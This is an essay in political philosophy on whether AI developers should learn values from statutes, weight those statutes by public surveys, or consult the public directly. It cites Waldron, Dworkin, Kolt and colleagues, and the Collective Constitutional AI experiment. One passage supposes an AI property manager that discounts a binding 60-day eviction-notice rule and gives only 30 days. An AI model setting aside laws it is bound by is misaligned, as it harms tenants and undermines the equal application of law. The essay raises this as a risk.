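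Nay relies on both reasons. He ranks statutes above polls as a measure of attitudes, and he argues that law has a legitimate authority that ethical theories lack, because it comes from widely accepted institutions. He thinks that without law, developers would need something like a council on AI ethics whose decisions everyone affected would respect, even those who disagreed, and he considers that hopelessly impractical. Surveys should help if the goal is accuracy. But people are supposed to respect the result of a fair vote even when they disagree with it, so a survey showing that many disagree is no reason to set it aside.

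### Why a losing voter might accept a law

*Procedural legitimacy* is the authority a law has because of how a legislature made it, whatever its content. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who asks why she should put up with a new law she thinks is wrong. Telling her that the law is right won't help, because she has thought about it and reasonably disagrees. She wants to know why some five hundred legislators should decide the matter instead of her, and why the ones who agreed with her didn't count for more. Waldron answers that she had an equal say in electing them, and that majority voting doesn't favor either side in advance and gives each opinion the most weight it can have while all opinions count equally.

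Thomas Christiano reaches a similar view in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People tend to see the common good from their own position in society, so even a well-meaning ruler will favor people like himself without noticing. Christiano argues that only giving everyone an equal say treats people as equals in a way they can all see. Someone who overrides the result puts his own judgment above everyone else's, as an engineer does when he decides that a statute should count for a third of its normal weight.

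A developer could reply that the engineer is only applying the public's judgment, as measured by a survey. Waldron's view of legitimacy gives this reply some force, because he thinks defending a procedure partly means showing that it is fairer than other available procedures that might have reached a different decision. He was comparing legislatures with courts that strike down statutes, and a survey does better than a court in one respect. If the citizen asks why these thousand people got to decide, the pollster can answer that everyone had the same chance of selection, which the nine justices of the US Supreme Court could not say.

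But the thousand people surveyed didn't know they were deciding anything, no one could campaign to change their minds, and voters can't remove the pollster. Respondents also don't have to listen to each other or compromise. *Democracy and Judicial Review* describes a view on which party competition is valuable because it encourages opponents to do both. Waldron gives the example of Britain's 1966 parliamentary debate on legalizing abortion. Norman St. John-Stevas, a Catholic who voted against the bill, praised the quality of the debate and the way the sponsor had introduced the bill. People who lose an opinion poll have no comparable reason to feel that the other side heard them.

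### Unpopular laws and unfair procedures

Political scientists often use responsiveness as the main test of how democratic a government is. Sabl (2015), in *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory*, points out that almost all political philosophers reject this test and use others. He thinks their reasons are sensible, and that responsiveness is neither a neutral standard nor a very persuasive one by itself. On this view, a gap between a statute and a survey isn't necessarily a fault in the statute. Legislators may have learned something during the debate, or protected someone the public was willing to sacrifice.

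But Sabl also thinks philosophers should respect ordinary people's existing opinions more, and worry more about evidence that the typical voter has little independent effect on policy. If laws instead follow the wishes of the wealthy and organized, that is troubling under many theories of democracy, including ones that don't value responsiveness for its own sake.

This suggests a reply to the procedural argument, which is that results lose some of their authority if a few people have captured the procedure. Waldron largely agrees. His argument assumes a legislature in reasonably good working order, where elections come close enough to giving citizens an equal say and people can reform them when they don't. He calls the way American states draw electoral districts disgraceful and suspects that American legislatures may have problems of their own. In Wisconsin in 2018, for example, Democratic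 candidates won about 53 percent of the vote for the State Assembly but only 36 of its 99 seats. That vote share overstates Democratic support a little, because Republicans didn't contest some districts. Still, a Wisconsin Democrat who asked why those 99 people should decide would have had good reason to reject the answer that the election gave citizens a roughly equal say.

The reply doesn't establish a developer's authority, because nobody automatically gains the authority a legislature loses. Waldron argues that even where legislatures work badly, someone has to show that judges would do better, and that relying on judges may make the legislature harder to reform. An AI company would also have to show that it would do better, and its claim to authority is weaker than that of the justices, since elected officials at least choose them.

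The reply also supports a different weighting. If unfair procedures are the problem, a law's weight should depend on how fairly it was passed. A developer would give less weight to Arizona's 1864 abortion ban because women had no vote when the territory passed it, and less to a clause that a lobbyist slipped into a long bill the night before the vote. Both would lose weight even if they were popular, while an unpopular law that followed hearings, an open debate and a fair election would keep its full weight. Surveys wouldn't set the weights, but a large gap between a law and public opinion would be a reason to check how the law was passed.

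### Obeying a law without extending it

Judges can handle laws they regard as mistakes in a way that avoids much of this conflict. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) argues that AI models already resemble judges. A judge extends the pattern of past decisions to a new case, and a model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt. Both need further guidance when those patterns support more than one answer. Caputo draws on two legal theorists who disagree about what that guidance should be. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the moral principles that best justify existing law, which Caputo compares to training a model on a written list of principles. Cass Sunstein thinks judges mostly reason by analogy between concrete cases, which is closer to training a model on a collection of decided cases.

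Dworkin's essay *Hard Cases* (1975) distinguishes between a law's authority over the situations it covers and its "gravitational force", meaning its influence on decisions about other situations. A judge who thinks a statute was a mistake must still apply it where its words apply, but she needn't extend its reasoning to other situations. According to Dworkin, one sign of a mistake is that the principle behind a law has lost so much support that legislatures are unlikely to pass more laws based on it. A survey could be good evidence of that loss of support.

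An AI system could treat the Sunday liquor ban in the same way. When taking orders for a shop, it would refuse to sell whiskey on Sunday, however unpopular the ban is, but when helping someone plan a Sunday party in another state, it wouldn't assume that the guests will disapprove of drinking. The survey affects only the decision about the party, which the legislature never made.

I think this is the best answer to the dilemma, but it leaves little of the procedural case for learning values from statutes. Nobody voted on the general attitude toward drinking that a machine infers from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Beyond Sunday sales, the ban is only evidence of public preferences, and a system that learns values should use better evidence when it is available.

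Sunstein's work gives another reason to be careful about inferring values from support for a law. He observes that people often agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it, and he thinks this helps a divided society make decisions. Churchgoers may support the Sunday ban because they want a day of rest, while liquor store owners may support it because they want a day off without losing customers to competitors. The same wording then reflects two quite different values, and a survey that measures only support for the ban won't distinguish them.

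### Two laws that most people opposed

In 1963 California passed the Rumford Fair Housing Act, which barred many landlords and sellers from turning people away because of their race. The next year about 65 percent of voters approved Proposition 14, which was meant to nullify the act by letting owners refuse anyone they chose. The courts later struck the proposition down.

In 2003 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. It also barred the government from negotiating prices with drug companies, as the industry wanted. Later polls repeatedly found that more than 80 percent of Americans wanted Medicare to negotiate, but Congress didn't start to lift the ban until 2022.

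If a developer halves the weight of every law that most people oppose, the housing law and the ban on negotiating drug prices both lose half their weight. A sliding scale isn't much better. If each law's weight equals its share of public support, the housing law gets about 0.35 and the ban gets less than 0.2, but the housing law does better only because fewer people opposed it. If 85 percent of Californians had voted for Proposition 14, the scale would have given a law against racial discrimination about as little weight as one that favors drug companies.

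Waldron reserves the phrase "tyranny of the majority" for cases where the people who lose a vote are also the people whose rights are at stake. The vote on Proposition 14 comes close, because most of the voters were white and the people who most needed the housing law were not. The Medicare case differs because the majority was objecting to a rule that raised its own costs. Waldron warns that losing a vote doesn't by itself make anyone a victim, since a minority can be wrong about its rights. The drug companies were also part of a minority, and they could argue that price controls would take away what they had earned.

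So the developer has to judge whose rights are at stake, and she can't settle that by polling the majority. In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2002) recounts a dispute about such judgments. Charles Beitz, a critic of Waldron, held that equal respect depends partly on what a decision does to people. Waldron replied that people disagree about which results are respectful, so building one answer into the procedure favors those who already hold it. A developer who protects the housing law and not the ban on negotiation is taking a side, though I think it is the right one.

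A good reply to the minority-rights objection is that legislatures answer to majorities too. State legislatures banned interracial marriage because most voters approved, and some of those bans lasted into the 1960s. Weighting the bans by recent surveys would have reduced their influence as attitudes improved. Surveys can therefore help a minority when opinion has become more tolerant than the law, but they harm it in the reverse case. In Britain, for example, Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965, although polls found that most people wanted to keep it. Waldron cites this period's reforms as evidence against the idea that popular majorities won't uphold minorities' rights. But on the death penalty, the legislators acted against the popular majority, so weighting by surveys would have reduced the law's influence.

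### Strong feelings, weak knowledge and missing people

A majority can also outvote a minority that cares much more, as when 55 percent of a state mildly favor banning a religious practice that means a great deal to the other 45 percent. Legislatures partly account for how strongly people care, because members trade votes on issues they care little about for votes on issues they care about a lot.

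Surveys can measure intensity too, if they make people choose between issues. In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of, say, 100 credits. One vote on an issue uses 1 credit, two use 4, and ten use 100. Someone can cast ten votes on a single issue or five on each of four, so exaggerating on one issue means giving up influence on others. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used this method in 2019 to rank bills they wanted to fund. Quadratic voting answers the objection fairly well for a short list of familiar issues, but it would be much harder to use for a thousand provisions that respondents have never heard of.

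If people invent answers about unfamiliar laws, correcting statutes with those answers makes the learner worse. In an earlier book, *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano suggested a division of labor in which citizens choose society's aims, and legislators and experts work out the means. A survey could follow this by asking how much people would pay for safer drinking water rather than how many micrograms of arsenic a liter should contain. This suits a value learner, which is meant to learn people's aims. But aims and means aren't always easy to separate. An economist sees a $15 minimum wage as a means of reducing poverty, while some workers think of it simply as what a fair employer pays.

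Excluding uninformed people altogether would be worse, because someone would have to decide who knows enough, and that person would then control the result. Southern states once used literacy tests, supposedly to screen out uninformed voters, but registrars applied them mainly to keep Black citizens from voting.

Surveys can include people who can't vote, such as immigrant farm workers, 16-year-olds and people in other countries who use the same AI system. But somebody has to decide how much each group counts. Counting every person in the world equally gives India and China more than a third of the total weight, while counting every country equally gives Iceland's 400,000 people as much influence as India's 1.4 billion. Laws on nuclear waste and pensions also affect future generations, who can't answer surveys. They can't vote either, so their absence is no reason to prefer statutes.

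### Who gave the developer this job?

Every correction requires choices that can decide the outcome before anyone is surveyed. Suppose 20 small states with 10 million people between them ban fireworks, and 10 large states with 90 million people allow them. Counting each state's law once gives two-to-one support for a ban, while weighting the laws by population gives nine-to-one support for allowing fireworks. The developer also chooses which provisions to ask about, how to word the questions and how much opposition is enough to discount a law.

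The best defense of weighting laws by surveys is that developers already make such choices, usually with less evidence and, as Kolt and colleagues complain, with little public scrutiny. A company that published its weighting rule before running the survey, and let an outside body write the questions, would be more open than developers are now and have less room to adjust the rule after seeing the results.

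A legislature could give surveys the authority that openness alone does not. Since 1975, Social Security payments in the United States have risen automatically with an index of consumer prices, which government statisticians build from surveys of prices and household spending. Nobody elects the households in those surveys, but their answers affect pensions because Congress passed a law linking payments to the index. A legislature could likewise tell developers which surveys to use and for what purpose. A company that ran the same survey on its own initiative might get equally accurate results, but a citizen who disliked them could still question the company's authority.

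### Unjust laws and a floor of rights

The difference between an unpopular law and an unjust one matters most when a system has to decide whether to obey. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about cases such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. Surveys don't help in either case, because an unjust law can be very popular. If developers weighted laws by support, they would give the most weight to the most popular laws, including unjust ones.

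Kolt and colleagues also warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. Survey weights could have this effect even if the developer meant them only for learning values. Suppose a town requires landlords to give 60 days' notice before an eviction, and most residents think that is too long. Two neighboring buildings use AI property managers from different companies. One system treats the rule as binding, while the other has learned to give it little weight and gives only 30 days' notice. The tenants then have different rights in practice, and they can't find out why by reading the law. The remedy is to exclude the weights from decisions about whether to obey a law, as in Dworkin's distinction.

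Officials also use discretion about which laws to enforce, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A prosecutor who ignores marijuana possession is doing something similar to weighting laws. But in most American counties voters can remove the prosecutor, and her decision applies in only one county. A single model's weighting of laws could affect every town where someone uses the model.

The simplest alternative is to treat law as a limit on conduct and learn values from other sources. Kolt and colleagues propose something close to this, with law as a lower bound that other methods have to supplement. Treating law only as a limit avoids the dilemma because the system obeys the statute for procedural reasons and never uses it as evidence of opinion. But it leaves open where the values should come from, so a company that adopted this approach could go on writing them itself.

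Another option is to let international human-rights law override both statutes and surveys. Kolt and colleagues mention this as a possible response to unjust domestic laws, and Anthropic's first published constitution for its Claude models included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Human-rights law would have to limit the survey-based corrections as well as the laws themselves. A single weighting rule treats the Rumford Act and the ban on negotiating drug prices alike. Human-rights law would forbid the developer to discount the Rumford Act for being unpopular, because the act protected people from racial discrimination, but it would still let the developer discount the ban on negotiating drug prices.

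A floor of rights settles a dispute only where people agree on what the right requires. Waldron argues that a bill of rights usually bears on a dispute without settling it. In 1964, supporters of Proposition 14 said they too were defending a right, that of owners to choose whom to sell to. International law has similar disputes. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to prohibit certain kinds of incitement to racial or religious hatred. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992 but rejected that requirement where it conflicts with American free-speech law. A developer who wanted one floor for the whole world would have to choose between two sincere views of free speech.

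A more cautious design would let either side block an action. In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) proposes something like this for governments. He argues that courts and legislatures should both be able to veto legislation that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights, without claiming that courts define rights better. An AI system built this way would not act on a value it had learned from statutes if either the legislature's rules or the human-rights floor gave it a serious reason not to. Similar reasoning supports accepting more mistaken acquittals in criminal trials to avoid mistaken convictions.

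A veto based on rights works only if doing nothing is the safer mistake. Waldron notes that between 1880 and 1935 American courts struck down about 170 labor statutes, many of them in the name of rights such as freedom of contract. Those rulings harmed workers whose employers could go on demanding 14-hour days. Similarly, a possible conflict with a landlord's privacy shouldn't keep an AI system silent when a tenant describes a dangerous gas leak.

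### Asking the public directly

Developers could also skip statutes and ask people how AI systems should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this with about 1,000 Americans. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers merged the most widely supported statements into a list of principles and used it to train a model.

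About half the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's list and did about as well on language and math, and raters found it equally helpful and harmless. This suggests that public input needn't make a model less capable. It doesn't show that the model had learned the public's values, since a test of social bias doesn't measure that.

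The majoritarian objection also applies to this kind of exercise. Caputo notes that such experiments involve only a tiny fraction of Americans, let alone people from other cultures. He also sees a difficult tradeoff between majoritarian control of AI and pluralistic approaches, which would let individual users or small groups have systems that reflect their own values. If 51 percent of participants prefer blunt answers and 49 percent prefer gentle ones, there is no obvious reason to give everyone blunt answers. Unlike a legislature setting speed limits, a company can let each user choose a tone. But user choice won't settle whether a system should help one person do something that harms another.

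*Collective Constitutional AI* did not simply count heads. Polis sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and the researchers favored statements with support in every group. The score is roughly the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. Take a group of 800 people and a group of 200:

| Statement | Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Score across groups |
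|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A majority count ranks statement A higher, while the Polis score ranks statement B higher. The Polis score protects a small group against a large one, provided that the group's members vote differently enough for the software to detect them as a group. But the method leaves out what divides people. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so the final list took no side. Any system that deals with the public will sometimes have to take a side, and its developer will then decide how it does so.

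Developers also decide what to do with the results. When Caputo wrote, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully incorporated its public deliberations into its models. Anthropic did add a principle on disability rights from its deliberation to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank answers to contested questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff drafted changes, adopted some and declined or postponed others. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the changes still needed the company's approval, whereas voters don't need permission from the legislators they instruct.

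OpenAI helped fund an experiment that measured whether people on the losing side accepted the result, the question Waldron's citizen raises. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to divisive requests, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed participants about the values behind their answers. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a map of which values people considered improvements on others. About 89 percent thought the final map was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value highest. That is encouraging for such divisive subjects, but all of these people had taken part. It is harder to win acceptance from people who had no say in the map, and they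 would be most of those who use or encounter an AI system.
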